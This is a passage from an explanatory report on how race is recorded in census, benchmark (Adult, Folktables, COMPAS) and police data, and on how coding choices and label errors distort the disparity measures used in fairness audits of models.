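The demographers also object to the idea that a colourblind count leads to colourblind government. They argue that nobody can objectively check even a colourblind policy for unequal effects without accurate demographic data. For example, journalists could find COMPAS's unequal false alarm rates only because another file recorded race.

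### Assigning race from records

The bureau already used administrative records in the 2020 census to update address lists, count some households that had not replied and help estimate missing details about people, according to a summary by the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2022). *Usage of Administrative Record Modeling in the United States 2020 U.S. Census* (Mulry, Mule and colleagues, 2023) describes how the bureau used records to list the residents of some addresses and their characteristics.

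In 2020, earlier answers and other records supplied the race of less than 5% of the population. Without a race question in 2030, the bureau would have to get race data some other way for nearly everyone if it wanted a full count by race. Contreras reports that the bureau has not explained how it would produce detailed counts, or whether records would replace people's own answers.

Whatever method it chose, the bureau would have to find the same person in several files, collect the race entries and choose between them when they conflict. The tax records it wants to use as evidence of where people live would not help, because federal tax returns do not record race. The demographers warn that in other records the race entry is often missing, incomplete or based on someone else's observation of the person.

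Conflicting entries are a problem because there are several reasonable ways to choose between them. For example, a woman who is 25 in 2030 might appear in four files.

| File | Year | Who chose the entry | Race recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 2020 | Her father | American Indian and white |
| Clinic | 2024 | A receptionist | White |
| Housing application | 2027 | She did | American Indian |
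| Hospital | 2029 | A nurse | White |

The bureau would count her as white if it used either the newest or the most frequent entry, as American Indian if it preferred what people wrote about themselves, and as both if it ranked its own census above other agencies' files. It could therefore get different counts of the American Indian population from the same files, depending on the rule.

The housing application is the best of the four for an auditor who wants self-identification, but the nurse's entry is more useful to an auditor studying how hospital staff treat patients they see as white. A single "best race" per person cannot serve both purposes, so auditors would need to know the bureau's rule for choosing it and how many people were assigned a race from each kind of file.

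### People without a record, and records that disagree

Many children under ten in 2030 will have no earlier answer to link, because they were born after the 2020 census and the ACS reaches only a sample of households. The bureau could infer a child's race from the parents' records, but it would then be choosing how to classify the children of mixed couples, a choice that parents campaigned in the 1990s to make themselves.

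People whom the census missed in 2020 also have no answer from that year for the bureau to reuse. In a letter about the trial census, the Congressional Hispanic Caucus cites 2020 undercount rates of 5.64% for American Indians and Alaska Natives living on reservations, 5.4% for children under five, and 4.34% for people who reported "Some Other Race". If the bureau relied on old census answers, it would have the least information about several of the groups it already undercounts.

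Judging by the linked census files that Liebler and colleagues studied, an earlier answer, where one exists, would probably work well for most non-Hispanic people who report only white, Black or Asian, but it would work badly for many American Indians, Pacific Islanders and multiracial people, who often change their answers.

Even those files probably overstate how well records in general would perform, because both of the answers being compared come from a household. In a clinic's records, the receptionist's judgement is another source of disagreement.

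Old answers also reflect the categories and coding used when they were collected. The 2020 form had no box for people of Middle Eastern or North African origin, so the bureau could identify them only if they had written in an origin. And if the bureau reused its 2020 codes, a white woman it had recorded as both white and Black because she wrote "South African" could not correct the record on a new form.

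### The response to the proposal

The public originally had 33 days to comment, until 13 October, but the bureau extended the deadline to 2 November. Hands Off Our Census (2026), a campaign against the rule, put the final number of comments at 149,928. Contreras cites an outside analysis of the 52,424 comments that the bureau had published by mid-October. It found that 86% opposed the proposal as a whole and 88% addressed the removal of race and ethnicity. These percentages measure only the opinion of people who felt strongly enough to comment, not that of the general public.

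According to The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026), 45 House Republicans wrote in support of the proposal, while 153 House Democrats and 26 senators filed their own comments. The senators, only one of whom was a Republican, asked the bureau to withdraw the rule.

Many objections concern civil rights enforcement. House Oversight Democrats (2026) argue that officials need census race data to identify discrimination and enforce the Voting Rights Act. MALDEF (2026), a Latino legal organisation, uses census data to investigate complaints about voting access and to bring lawsuits. It expects the proposed changes, taken together, to worsen the undercount of Latinos and make them less visible. Brookings' *The Trump administration wants to eliminate census questions on race* warns that Native American rights and funding would suffer. The evidence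 on record linkage makes that worry plausible, since American Indians often change their answers and the 2020 census missed many who live on reservations.

Businesses have objected too. In *Proposal to End Race and Ethnicity Data in 2030 Census* (2026), the Insights Association, the trade body for market researchers, predicts "significant costs and huge risk" for the industries that rely on market research.

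Civil rights advocates also told Axios that the change would give the government more power to determine people's race. This would partly reverse the shift in the 1960s, when mailed forms let households choose their own answers. Many of the linked records would still be earlier self-reports, but a person could no longer change their answer by filling in the next census.

The administration's main answer to all this is still the proposal, in which the bureau argues that the count has one purpose and that race data can come from elsewhere. The bureau must consider the significant comments before it issues a final rule, and it had not issued one by early December.

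In *The Census Residency Requirements Proposed Regulation is Likely to Be Finalized*, Marcum (2026) expects the administration to adopt the rule almost unchanged, but he thinks the administration might restore the race and ethnicity questions to show critics that it considered their comments. Opponents could also sue, partly because the bureau allowed less than 60 days for comment on a major rule. Marcum thinks the rule is most likely to fail because the next administration, which takes office in 2029, reverses it. The bureau must send Congress the census topics by 1 April 2027 and the exact questions by 1 April 2028, so a reversal would force its staff to redesign and test the form shortly before the census.

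### Survey weights

The bureau keeps individual census answers confidential, so auditors cannot look up an applicant's race in the census and use the totals instead. A bank can compare approval rates between groups in its own files without these totals, but it needs them to compare its applicants with the local population. An auditor also needs them to estimate applicants' race when nobody asked for it.

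Many of the population figures that auditors use come from surveys, which statisticians correct with census totals. Suppose 20% of a city's adults are Black, but Black residents answer a survey less often and make up only 100 of its 1,000 respondents. A statistician who knows the true share counts each Black respondent twice and everyone else 0.89 times, which brings the Black share back to 20%. To match several totals at once, statisticians use raking, in which they adjust these weights to fit the known totals for age, then sex, then race, and repeat until the sample fits all of them.

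Without a census total for race, the survey might put the Black share at about 10% when it is really 20%. If 12% of a bank's applicants are Black, the bank would then seem to attract more Black applicants than expected, when it actually attracts fewer. Weighting by age, sex and neighbourhood would correct part of the error, because these are related to race, but without a full count the statistician couldn't check how much.

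The bureau's assurance that the American Community Survey can still ask about race is only partly reassuring, because it is a sample survey and, as the demographers point out, its estimates depend on census benchmarks. The bureau could carry the 2020 race counts forward by adding births and migrants and subtracting deaths, but errors in those additions would build up over the decade. The starting figures would also still reflect the new coding rules of 2020.

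### Population denominators

Census counts are also the denominators of many rates, such as those for crime, public health and employment (Anand, Jarosz and Dick, *The proposal*, Hands Off Our Census, 2026). An auditor may need the same kind of rate to assess a model that a government applies to a whole population.

Suppose a county has 9,000 white and 1,000 American Indian residents, and a model flags people there for benefit-fraud checks. Each year it flags 450 white people and 100 American Indians, according to the race they gave the benefits office. Suppose also that the Census Bureau builds its race counts from linked records, which misclassify 20% of American Indians as white and 1% of white people as American Indian.

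| | True population | Population from records | True flags per 1,000 | Flags per 1,000, using records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9,000 | 9,110 | 50 | 49 |
| American Indian | 1,000 | 890 | 100 | 112 |

The auditor would calculate that the model flags American Indians at 2.3 times the white rate, when the true ratio is 2.0, because the errors lower the American Indian population count by 11% but barely change the white count.

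Random label errors in a bank's file shrink the measured gap, as the earlier formula showed. Here the error widens the gap, because the flags are labeled correctly and only the population counts are wrong. If the records had added more white people to the American Indian group than the number of people they removed from it, the ratio would have been too low. An auditor therefore cannot assume that errors in official counts make a disparity look smaller.

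### Neighbourhood counts

The full count matters most in small areas. Lending auditors often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) to estimate the probability of each race from a person's surname and address. This method requires data on the racial composition of each neighbourhood.

A sample survey is a poor substitute at this scale. If a survey reaches 60 people at random in a neighbourhood where 10% of residents are Asian, its estimate of the Asian share will usually fall between about 2% and 18%. The real uncertainty is larger because surveys reach whole households, whose members tend to share a race. Statisticians can enlarge the sample by combining several years of responses, but the result is an average over those years and may miss recent change.

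Another part of the rule would affect these counts even if the bureau restored the race question. It would let the bureau protect privacy only through coarsening (publishing broader areas or categories) and suppression (withholding numbers). The demographers warn that this could greatly reduce the detail in published data and delay their release. They cite the bureau's "indefinite delay" of the one-year ACS estimates for 2025 as evidence.

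These limits have an advantage for auditors, because the published counts would contain no deliberate random error. But withholding counts would leave auditors with no data for some neighbourhoods, whereas slightly altering them would still provide an approximate count for every neighbourhood. Most of the missing counts would be in neighbourhoods where a group is small, since small counts are the most likely to identify someone.

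If the ban takes effect and lasts through the 2030 census, the 2020 census will remain the latest full count of self-reported race by neighbourhood until at least 2040. An auditor in the 2030s could choose among the 2020 figures, a small survey sample and any figures the bureau compiles from records. Running the audit with more than one of these sources would show how much the result depends on the choice of data.

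## Census survey data as a machine-learning benchmark

Researchers who invent a fairness method need data about real people to test it. The Census Bureau publishes samples of individual answers to its surveys, without names and with only approximate locations. Machine-learning researchers have turned these files into benchmarks, shared datasets that many teams use to test their methods and compare results. The race and sex columns of a benchmark supply the group labels for hundreds of papers, often by people who have never seen the survey form.

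### The Adult dataset

The best known of these benchmarks is Adult, which Barry Becker and Ronny Kohavi donated to the UCI Machine Learning Repository in April 1996. It has 48,842 rows, each describing one person by 14 features such as age, education and occupation, and the task is to predict whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. The repository's *Adult* (1996) page lists five race values ("White", "Black", "Asian-Pac-Islander", "Amer-Indian-Eskimo" and "Other") and two sex values ("Female" and "Male").

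The Adult dataset's page gives the source as the "1994 Census database", although there was no census in 1994. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) traced the data to the Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly survey of about 60,000 households that produces the official unemployment rate. Ding, Hardt and colleagues searched more than 400 candidate variables for ones that matched Adult row by row, because Adult's documentation did not name any of the survey's variables. They found exact matches for 13 of the 15 columns, counting income.

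Adult's five race values come from the CPS. According to IPUMS, a University of Minnesota project that distributes census data, the CPS had at most five race categories until 2002 and let people report only one. One of the five, "Other", was already obsolete when Adult appeared. According to a note in IPUMS's *UH_RACE_A4*, the Census Bureau began moving everyone who answered "Other" into one of the four main categories in January 1996, because a large increase in "Other" answers had made it severely underestimate the American Indian and Asian populations.

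Adult has no Hispanic value, although the survey asked about Hispanic origin. According to the *Methodology* of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that prepares CPS data for researchers, this was a separate question before 2003. Adult's creators left out the answers. The dataset does record country of birth, so a researcher can identify people born in Mexico or Cuba, but that column doesn't distinguish a Mexican American born in Texas from anyone else born in the United States.

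Adult became a standard test mostly because it was convenient. Ding and colleagues believe that Calders and colleagues first used it in a fairness paper in 2009, and chose it partly because it included sensitive attributes such as race and sex. An earlier paper on discrimination had used a German credit dataset, which was smaller and never became as popular. In 2013 Zemel and colleagues tested an influential method on Adult, which gave later researchers a reason to use the same data for comparison. Two widely used software packages, AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, then included Adult as a ready-made example.

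By 2021, more than 300 fairness papers had used the Adult dataset. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) lists dozens of them. This history has little to do with whether the race column was suitable.

### The income threshold

Ding and colleagues mainly criticize the outcome, whether a person earns more than $50,000, rather than the group labels. In 1994, when the median income in the United States was $26,000, that threshold excluded 76% of all people, 88% of Black people and 89% of women.

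With a threshold this high, a model can be accurate for Black people and women without learning much about them. A model that predicted "under $50,000" for every Black person would be right about 88% of the time. A standard model trained on Adult is 91.4% accurate for Black people and 92.7% accurate for women, compared with 85% overall. Anyone who judged fairness by accuracy would conclude that the model works best for the groups that earn least. Ding and colleagues point out that this is unusual, since models often perform worse for disadvantaged groups.

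Their reconstruction of Adult includes each person's actual income, so they could move the threshold for counting someone as a high earner. At thresholds from about $6,000 to $70,000, they tested three kinds of fairness method: changing the data before training, adding a fairness constraint during training, and setting separate cut-offs for each group afterwards. Achieving demographic parity reduced accuracy much more at thresholds near $25,000 than near $50,000. At high thresholds, so few people counted as high earners that the equal opportunity results were too uncertain to compare the methods. A researcher who tested a method only on the original Adult, which uses a $50,000 threshold, could therefore underestimate how much accuracy it would lose at a more ordinary threshold.

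### Folktables

To replace Adult, Ding and colleagues released Folktables, a software package that downloads public ACS files and turns them into prediction tasks. They defined five of these tasks.

| Task | What the model predicts | People included | Rows in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Income above $50,000 | Workers over 16 with an income of at least $100 | 1,664,500 |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Public health insurance | Under 65 with an income below $30,000 | 1,138,289 |
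| ACSMobility | Same address as a year ago | Aged 18 to 35 | 620,937 |
| ACSEmployment | Being employed | Aged 16 to 90 | 3,236,107 |
| ACSTravelTime | Commute longer than 20 minutes | Employed people over 16 | 1,466,648 |

ACSIncome keeps Adult's $50,000 income threshold so that it can stand in for that dataset, but users can change the threshold. The threshold is also less extreme now, because about 37% of the people in the 2018 data earned more than $50,000.

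The ACS is a good source in several ways. The Census Bureau sends it to about 3.5 million households a year, which are legally required to answer, and documents every variable. Many machine-learning datasets contain whatever was easy to collect, so it is unclear whom they represent. Folktables also covers every state and Puerto Rico from 2014 to 2018, so researchers can check whether a result holds across places and years.

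Fairness results from one state often do not hold in another. Setting separate cut-offs to achieve demographic parity reduced accuracy by less than 1% in some states and nearly 5% in others. A model that achieved parity in one state could also fail to achieve it in another. Results were steadier over time. Models trained on 2014 data became slightly less accurate by 2018, but their demographic parity gaps barely changed. All of those years came before the Census Bureau changed its race coding in 2020, so this stability does not show that a fairness result would hold if the labels changed.

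More data did not remove racial disparities. In the reconstructed Adult data, a model correctly identified 58.0% of white high earners and 46.5% of Black high earners, a gap of 11.5 points. In the 2018 data, which included more than 30 times as many people, the gap was 14.8 points.

Ding and colleagues intended Folktables for comparing methods, and they warn against using it alone to study inequality in America. Folktables has not fully replaced Adult. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes Adult, COMPAS and a German credit dataset as the field's de facto benchmark, and reports experiments on both Adult and the Folktables tasks. The software package folktexts turns Folktables tasks into questions for language models, so tests of these models now include the same race codes.

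### The race code and the separate Hispanic variable

All five tasks take race from an ACS variable called RAC1P, which has nine codes:

1. White only
2. Black only
3. American Indian only
4. Alaska Native only
5. American Indian or Alaska Native with no tribe named, or with tribes from both groups
6. Asian only
7. Pacific Islander only, including Native Hawaiian
8. "Some Other Race" only
9. More than one race

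This is more detailed than Adult's five values, but the detail is uneven. Codes 3, 4 and 5 divide a small population into three, partly by whether people named a tribe, so two sisters who tick the same box can get different codes if only one of them writes "Navajo". Everyone with origins in India, China or the Philippines shares code 6. Code 9 combines people who are Black and white with people who are Asian and white, although lenders or employers may treat the two groups differently.

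The race variable has no code for Hispanic origin because the ACS form asks about it separately. The form, reproduced in the World Bank's *2015 American Community Survey* (2025), tells people to answer both questions. The public file stores the answer on Hispanic origin as HISP, which IPUMS's *US2022A_HISP* describes as "Recoded detailed Hispanic origin". None of the five Folktables tasks includes HISP, so researchers who use the tasks as supplied will compare white and Black people without knowing how many in each group are Hispanic.

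This omission is easier to correct than Adult's because Folktables lets users define new tasks from the full ACS file, so they can add HISP with a small change to the code. But many people will use a ready-made copy, such as Fairlearn's *ACSIncome*, which provides the 2018 data with ten features and leaves out Hispanic origin.

### How a recoding changes a result

Suppose a model makes predictions for 1,000 people. It gives the favourable prediction to 40% of the 600 non-Hispanic white people, 20% of the 200 Hispanic white people and 25% of the 200 non-Hispanic Black people.

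| Grouping | Group | Favourable predictions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race alone | White | 280 of 800 | 35% |
| | Black | 50 of 200 | 25% |
| Hispanic origin as its own group | Non-Hispanic white | 240 of 600 | 40% |
| | Hispanic | 40 of 200 | 20% |
| | Black | 50 of 200 | 25% |

For the same model and survey answers, the demographic parity gap depends on how people are grouped. When they are grouped by race alone, the gap between white and Black people is 10 points. When Hispanic people are a separate group, the gap between non-Hispanic white and Black people is 15 points, and the largest gap, between non-Hispanic white and Hispanic people, is 20 points.

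The size of the difference is easy to calculate:

white rate = non-Hispanic white rate − h × (non-Hispanic white rate − Hispanic white rate)

Here h is the share of white people who are Hispanic, which is a quarter in this example. The rates for non-Hispanic and Hispanic white people differ by 20 points, so merging the two groups lowers the white rate by 5 points and narrows the gap with Black people by the same amount.

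This matters for comparisons between states because h varies widely. If the model treated each of the three groups exactly as before, the white-Black gap would be 14 points in a state where 5% of white people were Hispanic and 5 points in a state where half were. A researcher using RAC1P alone might conclude that the model was much fairer in the second state. This could explain some of the variation between states that Ding and colleagues found, but measuring how much would require HISP.

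The recoding also affects attempts to fix the model. A developer who uses race alone could raise the rate for Black people to 35% and report a gap of zero. The rate for Hispanic white people would still be 20%, and the fairness method could not detect this.

Real ACS data are messier than the example because Hispanic people appear under every race code, particularly "Some Other Race". To make a separate Hispanic group, a researcher has to take people out of all nine codes, including Hispanic people coded as Black. The 2024 federal race standard lets people be both Black and Hispanic, but an analysis that needs non-overlapping groups has to put them in one. Neither choice is neutral, so it is best to report the results both ways.

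### The categories that researchers choose

Researchers who use a census survey can merge or drop its categories. To find out what researchers do in practice, Abdu and colleagues selected papers from the FAccT conference whose abstracts mentioned fairness, bias, discrimination or disparities and whose text mentioned race. Of the 60 papers, 24 mentioned race without defining any groups, 12 used an abstract symbol for the group that whoever applied the method would fill in, and 24 named specific categories.

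Eleven of those 24 papers compared Black and white people. Three compared white people with everyone else, two compared Black people with everyone else, and two used skin tone. Eight used more than two racial categories, and because some of these papers used more than one scheme, there were nine different schemes among them. All nine included Black and white, seven included Hispanic and five included Asian. No paper used the census's exact categories.

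Only three papers explained how they handled multiracial people. One put them in a "mixed" group, another counted them as "other", and the third left them out. If a paper compares Black and white people without explaining this, readers cannot tell whether someone who is both counts as Black, as white, as both or not at all.

Nine of the 24 papers gave a reason for their categories, but some of the reasons had little to do with race. One team kept a combined race and ethnicity field because that was how the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office stored it. Another reduced race to "White" and "not White" because some of the algorithms it was testing could handle only two groups. A third had no sensitive attribute in its data, so it used the first binary feature instead.

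Abdu and colleagues think different studies can use different categories. A study of cameras may need skin tone, for example, while a study of employment law needs the legal categories. But they object that researchers rarely explain their choice, which makes it possible to pick a grouping that hides discrimination. In the example above, someone who wanted the model to look fair could report only the 10-point gap without saying anything false.

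The study covers the first three years of one conference, and the first author did all the coding. Abdu and colleagues note that the conference has since become more self-critical. Their results are therefore weak evidence about current papers, but they show that a paper whose source data uses official categories may not use them in its analysis.

### Hiding labels compared with rerunning the audit

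Even with suitable categories, an auditor may not have a label for everyone. Yash Tomar tests how much this matters in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, using four of the Folktables tasks and ACS data from 2018, 2019, 2021 and 2022. Each simulated audit compares an ordinary model with four methods meant to improve it and recommends one of the five by a fixed rule. Tomar ran the audits on 28 divisions of the data for each task. In 25 of these, the test data came from a state that was not in the training data.

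Tomar then hid some of the race and sex labels from the fairness methods and checked whether the audit still recommended the same method. Some runs hid labels at random, and others hid more labels for smaller groups. The recommendation changed in 37.3% of comparisons, so missing labels seem to make audits unreliable.

But the recommendation changed even more often, 53.8% of the time, when Tomar reran the audits with no labels missing and a different random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. Hiding every label changed the recommendation 43.7% of the time when identical models were counted as one. The audit had originally put this figure at 60.2% because some of the methods produce exactly the same model as ordinary training when they have no labels, and it had counted a switch between identical models as a change.

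Tomar acknowledges that the two comparisons are not quite equivalent. A rerun also draws a different sample of people, while hiding labels does not, so a rerun on the same people would probably have changed fewer recommendations. More importantly, Tomar hid the labels only from the methods and used the complete labels to measure the results, which a bank that does not know its applicants' race cannot do. The experiment shows that the choice of method was already unstable, but not that an auditor can measure a disparity without labels.

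Tomar's data also span the 2020 coding change, so RAC1P's code for two or more races covers a much larger and more Hispanic group in 2021 than in 2019. If a model is trained on the earlier years and tested on the later ones, the same code covers a different group in testing than in training.

### Why the worst-off group keeps changing

Auditors often want to know which group a model works worst for. Tomar combined the nine race codes with the two sex values to make 18 possible groups, and measured the model's accuracy for each. Tomar excluded groups with fewer than 25 people in the test data to avoid judging a group on too few people.

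On average, this rule left 6.6 of the nine race codes and 12.2 of the 18 race-by-sex groups in an audit. At least one race code was missing from 86% of the audits.

The worst-off group was hard to identify even among those that remained. Tomar looked at cases where separate cut-offs had reduced a gap by race or sex but lowered the accuracy for the worst-off race-by-sex group. In 73.4% of them, the worst-off group differed from the one under the ordinary model. But the worst-off group also changed 58.4% of the time when Tomar trained the ordinary model twice with different seeds. The cut-offs therefore account for a difference of only 15 points, and most of the changes are not evidence that they shifted the harm from one group to another.

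Small samples explain much of this. If a model is right for 75% of a group and is tested on 25 of its members, its measured accuracy will usually fall between about 58% and 92%. With 134 people, the median size of the worst-off group in the cases with separate cut-offs, the range is still about 68% to 82%. If the model is 75% accurate for each of 12 groups of that size, the lowest measured accuracy will typically be about 69%, which an auditor could easily mistake for a serious failure. If the test were repeated on new people, a different group would score lowest 11 times out of 12.

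Tomar's figure of 58.4% is well below that, so the ranking is not pure chance. But an auditor who has run the audit only once should not announce that the model is worst for, say, Asian women. Running the audit several times and reporting how often each group comes last would be more honest, and would take only more computing time.

### What this means for small census categories

Most of the COMPAS papers deleted small groups, which is a poor solution, but keeping every group and reporting its rate is not enough either. Ding and colleagues warn in the Folktables documentation that testing on datasets with few members of a subgroup may give the illusion of "checking a box" for fairness.

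With census surveys, using more of the data is often a better option. If a group makes up 0.2% of the population, a test set of 5,000 people from one state will include about ten of its members, and the 25-person rule will remove them. A national test set of 330,000 will include about 660, enough to measure the model's accuracy to within about 3 percentage points. But this gives a national average, and fairness results vary between states. An auditor can also combine several years of data after checking the variable changes that the Census Bureau lists with each release, as in its *2024 ACS PUMS Estimates*.

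Merging codes also helps if the merged group still makes sense. An auditor can combine codes 3, 4 and 5 into one American Indian and Alaska Native group and lose little in most analyses. Combining them with Pacific Islanders as "Other" would also produce a larger group, but the result would not describe any specific population. With or without merging, the report should list the groups that were too small to assess and the number of people in each.

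Collecting more data will not fix the labels. For groups whose members often change their answers, such as American Indians and multiracial people, a large sample can produce a precise rate for a category whose membership is still uncertain.

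## Race recorded by police and courts

An officer usually chooses the race recorded in a police file, often at the roadside or during an arrest, whereas in a census survey someone in the household chooses each person's race. The police labels pass to courts and prisons, and from there into the datasets that researchers use to test models for unfairness.

### The labels in the COMPAS data

The best-known example is the COMPAS file. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the COMPAS risk scores of 18,610 people from the Sheriff's Office of Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that reporters kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. Among defendants whom the police did not arrest again within two years, COMPAS had rated 45%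 of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk.

The reporters took each defendant's race from the Sheriff's Office, which used a single list of Black, white, Hispanic, Asian and Native American. A Black man from the Dominican Republic could be recorded as Black or Hispanic, but not both. In 343 cases the entry was "Other". Hanna and colleagues point out that ProPublica did not explain how the office had measured race, and that police practice differs between municipalities.

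*Race and Ethnicity (Mis)measurement in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* (Finlay, Luh and Mueller-Smith, 2024) gives the most detailed account of how such labels arise. It draws on interviews with seven people who had worked with justice records and on five sets of official procedures, covering eight states in all. The most important document was usually the police incident report, in which the arresting officer records the suspect's race. Courts typically copy that entry. Later agencies rarely correct it, because agencies tend to pass records forward but not back, and a correction takes legal or bureaucratic effort. Many of Broward's labels probably arose this way, but nobody has documented it for that office.

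Finlay and colleagues also measured the errors by linking justice records from 2000 to 2019 to race data held by the Census Bureau, most of which came from the person or a relative. The two sources differed for 17% of defendants and 10% of prisoners. Prison records are probably more accurate because many prisons let new inmates state their own race, and staff may use the answer when they assign cells. Agencies usually recorded the race of Black and white people accurately, and made most of their mistakes with Hispanic, Asian, Pacific Islander and American Indian people. Officers did not cause all of the mismatches, since American Indians in particular often change their own answers between censuses.

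Some agencies cannot record certain groups. Of the 23 state prison systems that Finlay and colleagues list, six report no Hispanic category and five report none for American Indians. Prisons increasingly send inmates' details to the Census Bureau electronically, so researchers may take a race label in the American Community Survey for self-identification when an arresting officer first recorded it.

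### What later users did with the COMPAS labels

Most researchers who use the COMPAS file reduce its six race values to two, in different ways. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) keeps only Black and white defendants. *Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations* (2025) compares Black defendants with everyone else, because some of the methods it tests against handle only two groups. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) instead keeps four groups, merging Asian and Native American defendants into "Other".

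The false alarm rate for Black defendants can be compared with the rate for white defendants or for everyone who was not Black, and the choice makes little difference. ProPublica's published counts imply rates of 23% for white defendants and 22% for everyone who was not Black. They also imply a rate of 19% for people who were neither Black nor white, which neither comparison shows. Agencies usually record Black and white people accurately, so ProPublica's main finding, which compares these two groups, is the one that label error is least likely to have distorted.

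Results for Hispanic defendants are much less certain. After controlling for age, sex, criminal history, the current charge and later arrests, ProPublica found that Hispanic defendants had about a third lower odds of a medium or high score than white defendants. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports bias estimates 5% to 9% higher for Hispanic people than for the rest of the population. The two analyses use different methods and comparison groups, so their results don't necessarily conflict. But both rely on the sheriff's Hispanic label, and if officers recorded many Hispanic defendants as white, both comparison groups also include Hispanic defendants.

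The police also supply the outcome in this dataset. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes that the file records new arrests, not new offences, so the outcome partly reflects where officers patrol. An audit of COMPAS therefore relies on the police for both defendants' race and whether they reoffended.

### Hispanic drivers recorded as white in Texas

A Texas law meant to prevent racial profiling requires officers to record the race or ethnicity of every driver they ticket, warn or arrest. The law treats Hispanic and white as separate categories. In November 2015 KXAN, a television station in Austin, reported that state troopers had been recording large numbers of Hispanic drivers as white.

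In *Finding Errors in Texas Data*, Collister describes how he and his colleagues at the station obtained more than 16 million records from the Texas Department of Public Safety (DPS), which employs the troopers, and sorted the drivers recorded as white by surname. The most common surname was Smith, followed by Garcia, Martinez, Hernandez, Gonzalez and Rodriguez. About 1.6 million of the eight million drivers recorded as white had Hispanic surnames, and thousands of those had home addresses in Mexico.

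A surname does not prove that someone is Hispanic, so the reporters also obtained about 150 tickets and 50 dashcam videos and interviewed some of the drivers. In one video, a driver tells the trooper in Spanish that he is from Mexico. The trooper, who is Hispanic and answers in Spanish, records him as white (Poynter, 2016). Troopers also recorded the wrong race for other minority drivers, including a man from Taiwan who said he looked nothing like a white man.

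The department's director, Steven McCraw, blamed technology, telling legislators that troopers relied on driving licences and national databases, which often listed Hispanic people as "white" or "other", according to The Texas Tribune (2015). If so, many of the labels were copied from older records rather than based on troopers' observations. However, McCraw had also confirmed to KXAN that troopers knew about the limits of the computer system and were trained to determine race themselves.

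In November 2015 McCraw ordered the department's troopers to ask drivers their race. About a month later he withdrew the order and told troopers to record what they believed the driver's race to be, then let the driver confirm or dispute the entry when signing the ticket. He also introduced regular audits of the data. KXAN (2017) reported that before its investigation up to 18% of drivers ticketed as white had Hispanic surnames, and that the share fell to 4% in 2016. This quick drop suggests that troopers could have recorded race correctly all along.

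The errors mattered because the department had used its statistics to answer accusations of profiling. McCraw told legislators that the racial breakdown of stops was in line with the state's changing population. Texas DPS's *2016 Traffic Stop Data Report*, which covers the first full year after the change, puts Hispanic drivers at 43.4% of stops and Hispanic people at 38.8% of the population.

The Texas Legislature then dropped "Middle Eastern" from the categories in a 2017 act, *H.B. No. 3051*. Troopers had used that category for 20,736 stops the year before. Federal officials added a similar category to the federal race standard seven years after the act.

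### How label error shrinks a disparity

Suppose troopers stop 1,000 white drivers and search 5% of them, and stop 1,000 Hispanic drivers and search 10%. The Hispanic search rate is twice the white rate. Now suppose the troopers record 30% of the Hispanic drivers as white, at the same rate whether or not they searched them. The recorded white group gains 300 drivers, 30 of whom the troopers searched.

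| | Recorded as white | Recorded as Hispanic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 50 of 1,000 (5.0%) | 100 of 1,000 (10.0%) | 2.0 |
| 30% of Hispanic drivers recorded as white | 80 of 1,300 (6.2%) | 70 of 700 (10.0%) | 1.63 |

The Hispanic rate is still correct, because the 700 drivers who remain are a fair sample of the original 1,000. The ratio falls because the white group now includes people whom troopers search twice as often. When the two groups are the same size,

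recorded ratio = R × (1 + m) / (1 + mR),

where R is the true ratio and m is the share of Hispanic drivers recorded as white. With R = 2 and m = 0.3, this gives 2.6 / 1.6, or about 1.63. If R is above 1, the recorded ratio is too, so random error of this kind can hide part of a disparity but cannot reverse it.

The error's effect on the search ratio also depends on group size. With 1,000 white drivers and 100 Hispanic drivers, the same 30% error would add only 30 people to the white group, and the recorded ratio would be 1.94. The recorded number of Hispanic stops would still be 30% too low. A state with few Hispanic residents could therefore report a nearly correct search ratio while badly understating how often its troopers stop Hispanic drivers.

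Like the earlier formula for gaps, the formula for ratios fails when the mistakes depend on the decision. Suppose the troopers still record 300 Hispanic drivers as white, but 60 of them are drivers they searched. The recorded search rates become 110 of 1,300 for white drivers (8.5%) and 40 of 700 for Hispanic drivers (5.7%), so troopers seem to search Hispanic drivers less often when they actually search them twice as often. If the troopers searched none of the 300, the recorded ratio is 3.7 instead of the true 2. In both cases troopers record 30% of Hispanic drivers as white, so an auditor who knows this error rate still can't tell which group troopers search more.

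### When the error depends on what the search finds

Officers may have had better reasons to search one group, so a higher search rate does not prove bias. Economists therefore often compare hit rates, the share of searches that find drugs, weapons or other contraband. If searches of Hispanic drivers succeed less often than searches of other drivers, officers are probably searching Hispanic drivers on weaker evidence.

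Suppose the troopers in the example find contraband in 20 of their 50 searches of white drivers and 20 of their 100 searches of Hispanic drivers. They again record 30 of the searched Hispanic drivers as white.

| | White hit rate | Hispanic hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 20 of 50 (40%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| 30 searches misrecorded at random | 26 of 80 (33%) | 14 of 70 (20%) |
| 30 failed searches misrecorded | 20 of 80 (25%) | 20 of 70 (29%) |

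Random mistakes reduce the gap in hit rates from 20 points to about 13. Mistakes confined to failed searches reverse it, making troopers seem to search Hispanic drivers on slightly stronger evidence than white drivers. The search rates are identical in the last two rows, so an auditor who looked only at search rates could not tell the two kinds of mistake apart. The auditor would need separate error rates for failed and successful searches to correct the hit rates.

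If a police force trained a model on the last row to predict which searches succeed, and used the race column as an input, the model could learn the same mistake, that being Hispanic makes a search more likely to succeed. A fairness audit that used the same column would not reveal the problem.

### Luh's study of the Texas troopers

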